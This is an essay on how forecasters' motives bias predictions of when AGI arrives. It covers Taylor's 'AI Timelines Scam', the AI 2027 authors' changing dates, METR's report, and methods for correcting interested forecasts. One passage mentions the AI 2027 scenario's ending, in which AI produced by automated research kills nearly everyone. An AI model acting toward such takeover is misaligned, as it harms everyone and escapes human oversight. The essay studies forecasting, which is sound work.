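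| Motive | Likely effect on the date | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hope for more time | Later | They dread what fast AI would do |
| Wanting their work to matter | Earlier, but not too early | AI fifty years away attracts few donors, and AI next year leaves no time for research |
| Fear of looking foolish | Usually later | Officials and academics may take an early date for science fiction |
| Loyalty to a community | Toward the community's usual date | A dissenter may seem to have left the cause |
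| Transhumanist hopes | Earlier | AI might end ageing while they are still alive |
| Friends or shares in AI companies | Earlier | Fast progress makes the shares valuable, and friends pass on their own optimism |

Friends at AI companies may also pass on real information, so their influence isn't always a bias.

Nobody has measured these effects, and effects in different directions don't necessarily cancel out. In experiments, Engelmann and colleagues found wishful thinking about threats but not about gains. If the same is true here, dread should move these researchers' dates later by more than transhumanist hopes move them earlier. But an electric shock in a laboratory is a poor model of human extinction, and many people who dread AI have built careers on expecting it to arrive.

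### Jessica Taylor's suspicion of short timelines

Jessica Taylor's 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam* describes an AI organisation that thought AGI would probably arrive within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, on the grounds that publishing them would help others build AGI sooner. Outsiders could not check the claim, and the claim made the organisation's own work look vital.

Taylor's argument holds even if nobody is lying. People who promise AGI soon attract money and attention. Researchers who publicly question the optimism annoy their colleagues, and Taylor gave the example of AI researchers' hostile Twitter replies to the sceptic Gary Marcus. Secrecy removes one of the few remaining checks. Outsiders would therefore hear confident talk of short timelines whether or not AGI was close, so they could learn little from it.

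Suppose people in the field would sound confident 80% of the time if AGI were near and 60% of the time if it were far away. Someone who had given near AGI a 30% chance should then raise that to only 36% on hearing them sound confident. Taylor also cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected such a breakthrough within ten years, as a sign that the pressures had a large effect.

The argument explains why people might believe in short timelines without good evidence, but it can't show that the evidence is bad. Taylor acknowledged that she would have written a very different essay, or none, if the technical arguments for AGI arriving soon had convinced her.

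### The replies to Taylor

Many readers objected to the word "scam". One said that unconscious bias isn't fraud, and that a writer who accuses people of lying and then retreats to saying everyone is biased has made a charge she can't support. Taylor answered that she didn't know how far Bernie Madoff was aware of lying, but that his pyramid scheme worked the same way regardless. That is a fair point about the harm to outsiders, but the difference between lying and bias still matters to anyone trying to detect the problem, because anonymity doesn't remove a sincere bias.

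Readers also disputed who was biased. One said that company founders might be too optimistic, but that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at non-profits, and many of those Taylor criticised were professors. People in those jobs could also be biased. Another reader pointed out that universities and research institutes sell advice, and people want more advice about a technology that seems both promising and dangerous.

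A stronger reply was that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias toward late dates. Several of the most famous AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, had said publicly that AGI was far away. Researchers who remembered the AI winters, when disappointed funders withdrew their money, feared that excitement would cause another. Cautious forecasts therefore looked more scientific than early ones, which looked like hype. Taylor agreed that people felt pressure toward mainstream opinions, including fairly late dates, but still thought the pressure toward early dates was important enough to write about.

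Alignment researchers may have felt pressure to be cautious too. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published an influential forecast that AI capable of transforming the world would arrive around 2050. Some readers later suspected that social pressure had nudged her toward a respectable date. They suspected the same of her colleague Joe Carlsmith, who had estimated only a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. Both later revised their estimates in the direction that general opinion had moved. That fits the suspicion, but new evidence could also explain why both their estimates and general opinion changed.

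Taylor's example of suppressed dissent turned out to be weak. One of the researchers she quoted replied that she had left out some context and that he was considerably more sceptical than Marcus that AGI would arrive soon, so his irritation with Marcus was not a defence of short timelines.

Her complaint about secrecy held up better. Her critics reasonably defended keeping some technical ideas private, since a researcher who thinks combining two methods would produce something powerful shouldn't announce it. But one critic also noted that such researchers can still publish the probability they give to each date and say what share of their reasons they are withholding.

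### The 20-year claim in 2026

The claim Taylor distrusted covers the 20 years to 2039, so nobody can score it yet. But it no longer looks extreme, since by early 2026 prediction markets also pointed to the 2030s. Todd found that nearly everyone has underestimated recent progress, though the AI Digest's worried volunteers forecast it fairly well. Six years after the original debate, one participant admitted having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical and economic impact, and said the boosters of 2019 had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives.

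Dismissing short timelines because of Taylor's essay would therefore probably have been a mistake. Her account of the incentives could still be correct, because people can reach a true conclusion for bad reasons, and the organisation's secret reasons may have been bad.

An independent inspector can partly solve the problem of secrecy. Anthropic justified its redactions to METR's October 2026 assessment much as Taylor's organisation had justified its silence. But METR had kept the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR, which doesn't sell AI but becomes more important if AI is dangerous.

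### A scenario named after a year

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025), who wrote *AI 2027*, provide the best case for studying these motives, because they have published their forecast dates, and their reasons for changing them, for almost two years. Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI. In one of the scenario's two endings, the AI that results from automated research kills nearly everyone by 2030. They called the scenario their "best guess" and said their goal was predictive accuracy.

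When *AI 2027* was published in April 2025, the date in its title was early by its authors' own estimates. According to AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2027 was about Kokotajlo's median when the project began in 2024, but his median had moved later before publication, and moving the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by the co-author Scott Alexander, gave Kokotajlo's new median as 2028. Alexander and others on the team had later medians, and he suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that they expected events to move more slowly in about four cases out of five.

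AI 2027 kept its title partly because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode, the single most likely year. A mode can be much earlier than a median if a forecast has a long tail of late dates. In early 2026, for example, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take until after 2050. Readers are unlikely to infer such a wide range from a year in a title. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario's front page explaining that their medians had been somewhat later than 2027.

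A wish to persuade may have played a small part in the choice of year. One co-author later said he had probably given some weight to telling people that things could get crazy very soon, though he wasn't sure this had affected the choice. A critic thought the authors had sacrificed their credibility in 2027 for attention in 2025. One of them replied that he had argued for a while for the title *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, and that the critic's complaint would have helped his case if it had come in time. Because the authors had published median forecasts later than 2027, this was at most mild strategic overstatement, but most people who heard of the scenario would have known only its name and not those forecasts.

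### The authors' changing dates

*AI 2027 Update* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, tracks the AI 2027 team's median forecasts over the scenario's first year. In 2025, FutureSearch had adapted the team's models to make its own forecast, which was later than the team's because the company expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention.

| Forecaster | April 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 | November 2026 |
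|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | 2027 |
| Eli Lifland | 2030 | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | 2027 |
| FutureSearch | 2032 | 2032 | 2031 | No update |

The milestone being forecast changed over time. Kokotajlo's first date is for the start of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The other dates for April 2025 are for AI that outperforms a company's best programmer. Most of the dates for early 2026 are for when an AI company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI to write software. The last column is for AI that can also replace a company's researchers. That is harder, so the authors moved their dates even further in 2026 than the table suggests.

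Kokotajlo said he pushed back his forecast in 2025 because he had better models of AI progress and because progress had been slightly slower than he expected. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for moving earlier again. The time horizons METR measures were growing faster, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Programming tools had become much more useful, and Claude Code was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year. The authors also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who were standing by predictions even earlier than the authors' own. These researchers have a stake in the outcome, but the authors reasoned that if nobody at the companies had expected automated programming by 2029, that would have been good evidence against it.

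One of the changes depended heavily on personal judgment. Kokotajlo had thought that a model would need a time horizon of three years, at 80% success, before it could replace programmers. He was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut this to one year. This removes about 1.6 doublings, which at four months per doubling brings the date forward by a little over six months, a large part of his total shift of about a year and a half.

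FutureSearch's forecast can't be checked for years, but in 2025 it seemed to be the better one, and by January 2026 Lifland had reached almost the same date. Then he and Kokotajlo moved back to earlier dates, and in April FutureSearch moved its own forecast a year earlier. It did so mainly because the news resembled the story. For example, a model had become a skilled hacker as a side effect of learning to program. FutureSearch admitted that it is hard to score a story in this way. If AI that outperforms the best programmers arrives at the end of 2027, the lateness ratio of FutureSearch's 2025 forecast will be about 0.4, similar to the energy agency's for solar power. If such AI takes until 2032, FutureSearch will have been right and Lifland and Kokotajlo's original dates much too early.

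### How bias can enter a model

In August 2026 the authors' dates moved slightly earlier. By then they were using three methods to predict when AI would replace programmers, based on time horizons, uplift and AI companies' revenue. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one keeps doubling at a steady rate:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

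The top row of this table contains Kokotajlo's estimates. The other two are variations that a hopeful or a sceptical person might defend:

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 months | 20 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.5 | 7 months | 32 | 42 months | February 2030 |

Each choice in the table is defensible, but together they move the date by almost two and a half years. A forecaster whose estimates are all slightly biased in the same direction can reach the date he already favours without noticing.

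Unlike most forecasters with a stake in the outcome, the authors acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased toward estimates that confirmed their existing views. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing their estimates, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he settled on his estimates for it.

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave him almost the same date, and this made him more confident. He had guessed the inputs before anyone calculated the results, so he could not have deliberately adjusted them to make the dates agree. But he guessed all of them himself, so a general feeling that AI would replace programmers in 2028 could have influenced every guess. The agreement would be stronger evidence if three people who didn't know each other's views had each supplied the inputs for one method.

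### The shift in November 2026

Lifland and colleagues changed their dates again after METR's report on Anthropic. They call the report the biggest single reason why all of them now expect AI to replace human researchers in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows it down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. From METR's findings, they inferred a level of AI-driven acceleration that even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance less than three months earlier.

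For one of their new methods, they ran their old model many times and kept only the runs that matched the acceleration. The median date in those runs was February 2027. But few runs matched, and the result is only as reliable as the model, whose predictions had just been badly wrong. When they also required the runs to match a slower figure for May 2026, the dates became later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

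The group published quickly because it thought the subject was urgent, and warned that the post might contain errors. In the same post, it calls for a pause in frontier AI development. The group therefore has a stake in whether people believe the forecast, although it may want a pause because it believes the forecast is true.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also argues that many of them should have shortened their timelines months earlier, since they could have guessed what METR would find inside Anthropic. A forecaster who can predict which way the next report will change his estimate should already have changed it. If Mowshowitz is right, some of these people had been waiting for an early date to become respectable, and their previous dates were too late.

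In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks people have shortened their timelines too much. He largely endorsed METR's findings at first but became less comfortable with them. He points out that METR measured the automation of AI research, while people with longer timelines mostly doubt that such automation quickly leads to AI that is superhuman at everything else. AI also may not have caused most of the acceleration. If Anthropic had twice as much computing power for experiments as its past growth implied, that alone would make progress about 1.24 times as fast, and a company would want to give its researchers more computing power if they had become more productive.

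Tadepalli also calls people's reactions "suspiciously asymmetric" and mentions posts by readers who felt physically ill because of the report. Someone in that state may give one report too much weight. But distress is also a natural reaction to news that really is bad, so it is weak evidence that the new dates are wrong.

### The authors' grades for their own scenario

Lifland and Kokotajlo have also graded their scenario, and more harshly than Kurzweil graded his predictions. In February 2026 they led with an estimate that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they got by averaging over categories of predictions. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, or 84% using the median, but they thought this was a worse measure. By August they estimated 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method. Some of that increase may be because they had dropped some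 of the older predictions.

The events that the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen around March 2028 if progress ran at 90% of the scenario's pace, and around January 2029 at 70%.

The scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, but in the February grading this uplift was at only 17% of the predicted pace. Critics complained that the 65% average mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. The grading also found that the public was paying much less attention to AI than predicted, and that China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. The most important measure had gone from far behind to ahead in nine months, which suggests very fast progress, very unreliable measurement, or both.

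An outside grader judged the scenario much less favourably. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared it with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. The tasks that AI could complete with 80% success were more than 100 times as long in the scenario as at either company. The comparison is harsh because the scenario's projection is based on benchmark tasks, which are tidier than real work, but the gap matters because the scenario is about AI doing real research.

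### Movement in both directions

Kokotajlo and his colleagues on *AI 2027* moved their forecasts later in 2025, which made the title look wrong and gave critics an easy joke. Had they been determined to defend an early date, they would have had little reason to do this. Suppose that after a disappointing year, an open-minded forecaster has an 80% chance of moving later and a stubborn one has a 40% chance. Someone who thought Kokotajlo equally likely to be either should then lower the chance that he is stubborn from 50% to 33%, so the revision is modest evidence that he is open-minded. Because he and his colleagues work together and rely on the same data, their revisions together provide little more evidence than one person's would.

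Revisions to a forecast are almost no evidence against a constant bias. Between April 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's published date moved from 2028 to late 2029 and then to mid-2028. A forecaster whose honest medians were 2031, late 2032 and then mid-2031, but who always stated a date three years earlier, would have published the same dates. Like the football fans, he would have learned from events but kept his bias.

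Kokotajlo's and Lifland's timelines contain a hint of bias. Lifland's median was about two years later than Kokotajlo's in April 2025, January 2026 and April 2026, even though both saw the same evidence and revised their forecasts in the same direction each time. Either at least one of them was leaning too far one way, or they weighed the evidence differently for reasons that a year of news didn't change. The gap doesn't show which of them was closer to the truth.

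### Planning for a date and believing in it

Many alignment researchers base their plans on AI arriving earlier than they expect, for good reasons. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, so each person's work matters more. Early AI may also be more dangerous, and researchers can more easily design work for a world that still resembles the present one.

A simple calculation shows how far this can justifiably go. Let *p* be the chance that AI arrives within five years, and let *m* be how many times more valuable a year of work is if it does. A researcher who divides her effort in proportion to expected value will give the early case a share of

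share = (*p* × *m*) ÷ (*p* × *m* + 1 − *p*)

If *p* is 20% and *m* is 5, the share is 56%. She should spend more than half her time on something she thinks has only a one in five chance of happening. (The exact division depends on how quickly extra work becomes less useful.)

Suppose a newcomer looks at what everyone is working on. About 56% of the projects assume that AI will arrive within five years, so he concludes that his colleagues give it about a 56% chance. He adopts that belief and makes the same adjustment for importance, so he spends 86% of his effort on the early case. If a third person copies him in the same way, the share rises to 97%. The community has gone from a 20% chance to near certainty without any new evidence.

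The same shift from "could" to "will" happens in conversation. "We could see the world transformed in a few years" is a good reason to act even if the chance is low, but people who hear it repeatedly may start to say that it will happen. In the debate about her essay, Taylor insisted on estimating the probability of each outcome before weighing how much each one matters, which keeps the two estimates separate.

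Overestimating the chance that AI will soon transform the world can lead people to abandon valuable work. A book on AI policy might take five years to write, publish and have an effect. If there is a 20% chance that AI will transform the world before then, the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. Its author might give up if she believed the chance was 86%, which would leave only 14%.

The argument for planning early also has limits. A research programme designed for next year may be useless in 2035, when the leading companies, kinds of AI and governments could be different. People who warn loudly about an early date may also be ignored later.

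### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Researchers who infer each other's beliefs from projects and conversation may get them wrong. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about when "digital minds" might arrive, meaning computers capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare at least roughly as great as a typical person's. They asked each participant how likely digital minds were by 2040 and what the median answer would be in the participant's own group. Accuracy on the second question affected how much participants earned.

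| Group | People | Average guess of the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds researchers | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics | 20 | 33% | 35% |
| Professional forecasters | 7 | 30% | 15% |
| People with no specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

The AI experts underestimated their colleagues by 18 percentage points, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in a hundred. The forecasters overestimated theirs, but there were only seven of them.

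Caviola and Saad consider several explanations. Participants may have thought they had special insight, or that other people were too conservative. Social pressure may stop people from talking about early dates, so everyone underestimates how many colleagues expect them too. Or the survey may have attracted people who expect digital minds soon, and participants may not have allowed for this.

Four of the five groups guessed between 30% and 33%, although their actual medians ranged from 15% to 50%. A simpler possibility is that people had little idea what their colleagues thought and picked a moderate number. If so, the academics' accuracy was mostly luck, because their real median happened to be close to what nearly everyone guessed.

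The survey was about conscious machines, and someone could expect AGI soon but doubt that it would be conscious. But 89% of participants thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI, so an AI expert who gave digital minds a 50% chance by 2040 probably expected AGI by then too.

The AI experts' mistake doesn't fit well with the theory that loyalty to a group leads people to predict early dates. People who copy their group should give the answer they expect from it, but these experts typically gave a higher one. Any influence from what they thought their colleagues believed would have made their own answers too cautious.

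## How to correct an interested forecast

Alignment researchers, like nearly everyone else who forecasts technology, have motives to give both early and late dates. A critic can therefore always find a motive, so finding one is only weak evidence that a forecast is wrong. A reader of Todd's March 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030* complained that it began with the opinions of AI company heads, who are "just outrageously motivated" to give short timelines. The reader compared them to tobacco executives, whom nobody takes very seriously on the safety of tobacco. But one could argue just as easily that AI companies have a motive to say dangerous AI is far away, because they dislike regulation.

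Scott Alexander gives the fullest version of this objection in *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019). He notes that he could be biased toward conservatism as a well-off straight white man, or toward liberalism as an atheist psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. People also notice biases against their own side more than biases in its favour. In one experiment, partisans on each side of the Israel-Palestine conflict thought that a video meant to be neutral favoured the other side. Having a stake in a question can also make someone better informed. A teacher arguing with a plumber about teachers' pay has more to gain but probably knows more about teaching, and people tend to emphasise whichever fact suits them.

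Alexander still thinks it is fair to mention a bias if it is news to the listener, if someone has measured it, or if a less biased source is available. Some technology forecasts meet these conditions. For example, anyone can compare Elon Musk's promises with what happened and consult forecasters who own no Tesla shares.

### What a motive changes

A forecast can be evidence in itself, because the forecaster may know something, and it can also come with arguments that other people can check. The forecaster's motive matters mainly when judging how much weight to give the forecast itself.

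Suppose, as an illustration, that a reader gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within three years. She then asks an insider at an AI company and a detached expert whether it will. The insider would probably say yes either way, while the expert is cautious and says yes only on good evidence. If *a* is the chance of hearing an answer when AGI is coming and *b* is the chance of hearing it when AGI isn't, her new probability is

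new probability = (0.2 × *a*) ÷ (0.2 × *a* + 0.8 × *b*)

| Answer | Chance of hearing it if AGI is coming (*a*) | Chance of hearing it if not (*b*) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider says yes | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Detached expert says yes | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Insider says no | 10% | 40% | 6% |
| Detached expert says no | 40% | 90% | 10% |

The insider's yes should raise her estimate only slightly, because he would probably say yes even if AGI weren't coming. His no should lower it a lot, more than the expert's no would, because the expert often says no even when AGI is coming. For the same reason, the expert's yes is more informative than the expert's no.

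An answer can be informative even when the person giving it has a strong motive. If the insider had seen private test results, he might say yes only 15% of the time when AGI wasn't coming. His yes would then raise the reader's estimate from 20% to 60%, the same as the expert's, even though he owned just as many shares. But these percentages are easy to manipulate. If she dislikes the insider, she could decide that he would say yes 85% of the time when AGI wasn't coming, and his yes would raise her estimate only to 21%. She needs evidence for the percentage she chooses, and his past forecasts are the best source.

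### Statements against interest

Political scientists have studied the same problem in advisers. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) builds on a model by Calvert to argue that leaders can learn things from a biased adviser that they can't from a neutral one. If an adviser who usually favours a policy recommends against it, the leader learns that something is seriously wrong with it.

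Voters seem to reason similarly. *Media Bias and Influence* (Knight and Chiang, 2008) found that newspapers' endorsements of presidential candidates swayed readers, but that a left-leaning paper's endorsement of a Democrat swayed them less than one from a neutral or right-leaning paper. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *Surprising endorsements affect election, study shows* (2008), expected endorsements changed voters' preferences by less than 1% and surprising ones by up to 3%. This shows that people allow for a source's interests, but not that they do so by the right amount.

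A biased source may still be worth consulting if it is better informed than the alternatives. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a well-informed but biased adviser, a less informed one who shares the leader's aims, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may at first drop the other adviser, because this keeps the informed one truthful. The leader replaces the informed adviser only when the bias grows larger still. Readers of forecasts have less control over what experts tell them, but they also have to choose between better-informed sources and less biased ones.

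Recognising a statement against interest requires knowing the speaker's interests. If the head of an AI company says AGI is twenty years away, he is probably speaking against his interests. The same forecast from an alignment researcher is harder to interpret, because it might cost her donations but also make her look level-headed to officials.

### Judging the arguments

If a reader can follow an argument completely and check its evidence, the identity of the person making it adds little. The price of solar panels fell by about 20% with each doubling of production whether Greenpeace or an oil company drew the graph. In the notation of probability,

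P(claim | argument, speaker) ≈ P(claim | argument)

The two sides are only approximately equal, because an expert is more likely to know of evidence against the claim and may have intuitions she can't put into words. An interested speaker also chooses which arguments to present. Suppose there are five good reasons to expect AGI soon and five good reasons not to. An enthusiast who presents only the first five can mislead his audience even though all five are sound. The audience should ask him for the best case on the other side, or get it from someone else.

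Armstrong and Sotala recommend judging non-experts' forecasts without knowing who wrote them. When that is impossible, readers can ask whether they would find a forecast more convincing if its author were the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. If so, they are judging the author rather than the forecast. Armstrong and Sotala also advise looking for unstated assumptions. Many early forecasts, for instance, said that AI would arrive when computers matched the brain's processing power. This assumes that building AI takes only steady work, which is much easier to predict than new ideas.

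### Correcting a forecaster by past results

Where the arguments can't settle a question, a reader can score the forecaster's resolved questions, estimate the typical error, and correct new forecasts of the same kind. For example, Hoga and Lehmann report that when Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance to events with a fixed date, the events happened 23.2% of the time. Events that could happen at any time before a deadline happened only 17.1% of the time when given the same chance. A reader could therefore lower a 25% forecast about a deadline to 17% but leave one about an election, which has a fixed date, almost unchanged.

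The sample of past forecasts has to be complete, or chosen by a rule that ignores how they turned out. Hoga and Lehmann describe the forecaster's dilemma, in which people check forecasts mainly after a disaster, so someone who always predicts disaster will seem more accurate than a skilled forecaster. Critics can also choose unfair examples without meaning to. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues from the past views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent alignment researcher. Its author later said he would add caveats to one of his examples or leave it out, because commenters had pointed out a more favourable interpretation.

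Most people have made too few forecasts for a precise correction. To tell a forecaster whose "70%" events happen 70% of the time from one whose "70%" events happen 60% of the time, a standard statistical test needs about 180 independent questions. Few company heads have made even ten clear forecasts, so a reader should apply only part of the error she observes. One way to do this is

corrected wait = promised wait × *R*^(*n* ÷ (*n* + *k*))

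where *R* is the forecaster's typical lateness ratio (actual wait divided by promised wait), *n* is the number of forecasts behind it, and *k* is larger when individual ratios vary a lot by chance. Suppose *R* is 2, *k* is 3 and the forecaster promises something in four years. After 3 past forecasts, the reader should expect to wait 5.7 years, and after 12, 7 years. Only a very long record would justify the full 8. If the reader also knows that people in similar jobs tend to be late, she can adjust toward their average ratio instead of toward 1.

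A correction for one kind of question may not suit another. In the 2022 tournament, the same superforecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in hydrogen and carbon capture. The AI Digest's volunteers forecast most benchmark scores well but were far off on revenue and public concern. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* suggests they did worse on real-world effects partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer. Ajeya Cotra later revised her 2020 forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, yet she came third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey, so a doubtful long-range forecast doesn't imply poor judgment about the next year.

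### When conditions change

Corrections also go out of date. Between February and August 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of how fast AI was progressing relative to *AI 2027*. A reader who still applied the February figure in August would have corrected too much.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) calls AI a forecasting anomaly because methods that work well in other fields have produced forecasts that were too low every year. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI published a solution to one in September. After several errors in the same direction, it makes sense to shift detached forecasts of AI toward faster progress, but this correction would make them worse if progress slowed. Some of the experts Alexander consulted doubt that there is a problem.

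If a forecaster's bias is constant, readers can learn from changes in his forecasts even if they can't estimate the bias. The same is true of reported uplift.

### Counting one bias twice

A reader who adjusts a forecast separately for each source of bias may count the same bias twice. For example, she might move an AGI researcher's date 18 years later for self-selection, because AGI researchers' dates were 18 years earlier than their colleagues', then another five years for wishful thinking and five for publication bias. But the 18-year gap already includes any wishful thinking that AGI researchers have and their colleagues don't. AI Impacts treats the gap between groups as the most that selection is likely to explain, since other biases and real expertise may also contribute to it.

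A correction based on a forecaster's track record already covers every cause of his errors. If his products take twice as long as he promises, doubling the time he gives for the next one corrects for hope, overstatement and poor planning. Adding more time because he owns shares would correct for the same bias twice.

AI Impacts also points out that selection effects bias forecasts only to the extent that the forecasts depend on personal judgment. If an optimist and a pessimist would get the same date from a published procedure, readers don't need to adjust the optimist's date for his optimism. Few forecasts meet this standard completely, because choosing the procedure still takes judgment.

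### Base rates from similar projects

Another way to correct a forecast is to ignore the details of the project and look at how similar ones turned out. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Almost nine in ten cost more than forecast, and the average overrun was 28% across all projects and 45% for railways. The researchers concluded that promoters were lying to get their projects approved. But a planner can add 45% to the estimate for the next railway without knowing whether that is true, because honest mistakes would call for the same correction. The British government has asked its planners to make such adjustments since the early 2000s.

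New technologies resemble one another less than railways do, so a forecast can depend heavily on which one is chosen for comparison. A reader who compares AGI to self-driving cars might double the promised wait, while one who compares it to solar power might halve the wait that cautious experts expect. Because readers can pick the comparison that gives the answer they want, they should try several and widen their forecast if the resulting dates are very different.

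### Bets and prediction markets

A bet gives people a reason to say what they believe, but the stake is often too small. If a founder's shares gain $10 million in value when investors believe his forecast, he can afford to lose a $10,000 bet on it. People also bet for reasons other than belief. Hoga and Lehmann cite experiments by Armantier and Treich in which opportunities to hedge affected the probabilities people stated. An employee with shares in an AI company might bet against rapid progress only as insurance.

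Prediction markets combine the bets of many people. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million resolved contracts in twelve subject areas from four platforms. Events happened about as often as the market prices implied, even early on, when information was scarce. But prices were systematically too high or too low in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026).

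Prices in long-range markets can also mislead because bettors have to wait for their money. Suppose a contract pays $1 at the end of ten years if AGI has arrived, and traders could earn 5% a year elsewhere. Someone who thinks AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by then should pay only about 25 cents (0.40 ÷ 1.05^10), so a reader who takes the price as a probability will think her estimate is 25%. A person who expects AI to kill everyone has even less reason to buy, since she would not be alive to collect.

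Prediction markets are better suited to near-term events. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* finds that bettors provide the information readers want mainly in markets that monitor risks, such as whether measles cases will pass a threshold this year. For AI, a market on next year's benchmark scores may therefore be more useful than one on the date of AGI.

### Debate between opponents

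In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find evidence that would settle the matter. The 2022 tournament had some of these features. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers rewarded participants for their own accuracy and for giving reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants therefore had a reason to help their opponents understand them.

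After months of discussion, the median AI expert still gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. But people who disagree about a forecast can still agree on how to test it. For example, Greenblatt published conditions for judging Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI more than a year before they fell due, though Anthropic has not said whether it accepts them.

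### Combining forecasts

The median forecast in the same tournament was much more accurate than a typical individual's, because people's separate errors partly cancel out. Any error they share remains, however. Suppose each forecaster's date is off by about 10 years for personal reasons, and all of them lean 5 years early. With *N* forecasters, the typical error of the average is

typical error = √(5² + 10² ÷ *N*)

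This gives an error of about 11 years for one forecaster and 5.4 years for 25, but even a thousand forecasters could not get the error below 5 years. Asking more AGI researchers therefore can't remove a bias they all share. Asking several kinds of people helps more, if each group gets a fixed weight so that the group that publishes most doesn't decide the result.

Combining more forecasts isn't always better. In the contest Wilson describes, a team of the ten best AI forecasters almost matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 lost to them by about 12 points a question. A reader can use this only if she can tell in advance which forecasters are good.

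AI forecasters offer a cheap second opinion, but it may not be independent of the market. *The copier line* analyses 423,396 market forecasts from ForecastBench, where the AI systems can see market prices. Of the 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better. One model's answers followed the prices almost exactly. Someone who averages the market price with a forecast like that may be counting the same information twice.

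### Whether people can correct themselves

The most direct evidence on correcting one's own bias comes from an experiment in *Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984). Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and one suggesting that they don't. People found the study they agreed with more convincing, and believed that reading both had strengthened their opinion. Asking people to be as objective as possible made no difference. But the bias largely disappeared in another group, who had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion.

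An enthusiast who sees a new AI result could likewise ask whether he would have called the test a good one if the model had failed it.

Thinking of many alternatives can backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, asked people to list ways a known event could have turned out differently. Those who had to think of ten found it difficult and became more convinced that the actual outcome had been likely. Two or three serious reasons for doubt may therefore do more good than a long list.

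Remembering one's own delays isn't enough to correct a forecast. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross found that students underestimated how long their work would take even after recalling how long similar work had taken. Their predictions became realistic only when they also had to describe how the current task could follow the same pattern.

Short courses in forecasting have helped too. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) analysed four years of tournaments on world affairs sponsored by American intelligence agencies. The organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to less than an hour of training in skills such as using base rates. The trained forecasters' error scores were 6% to 11% lower than untrained forecasters' scores. On the common squared-error scale, where 0 is perfect, an improvement of that size would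 reduce a score of 0.20 to between 0.178 and 0.188.

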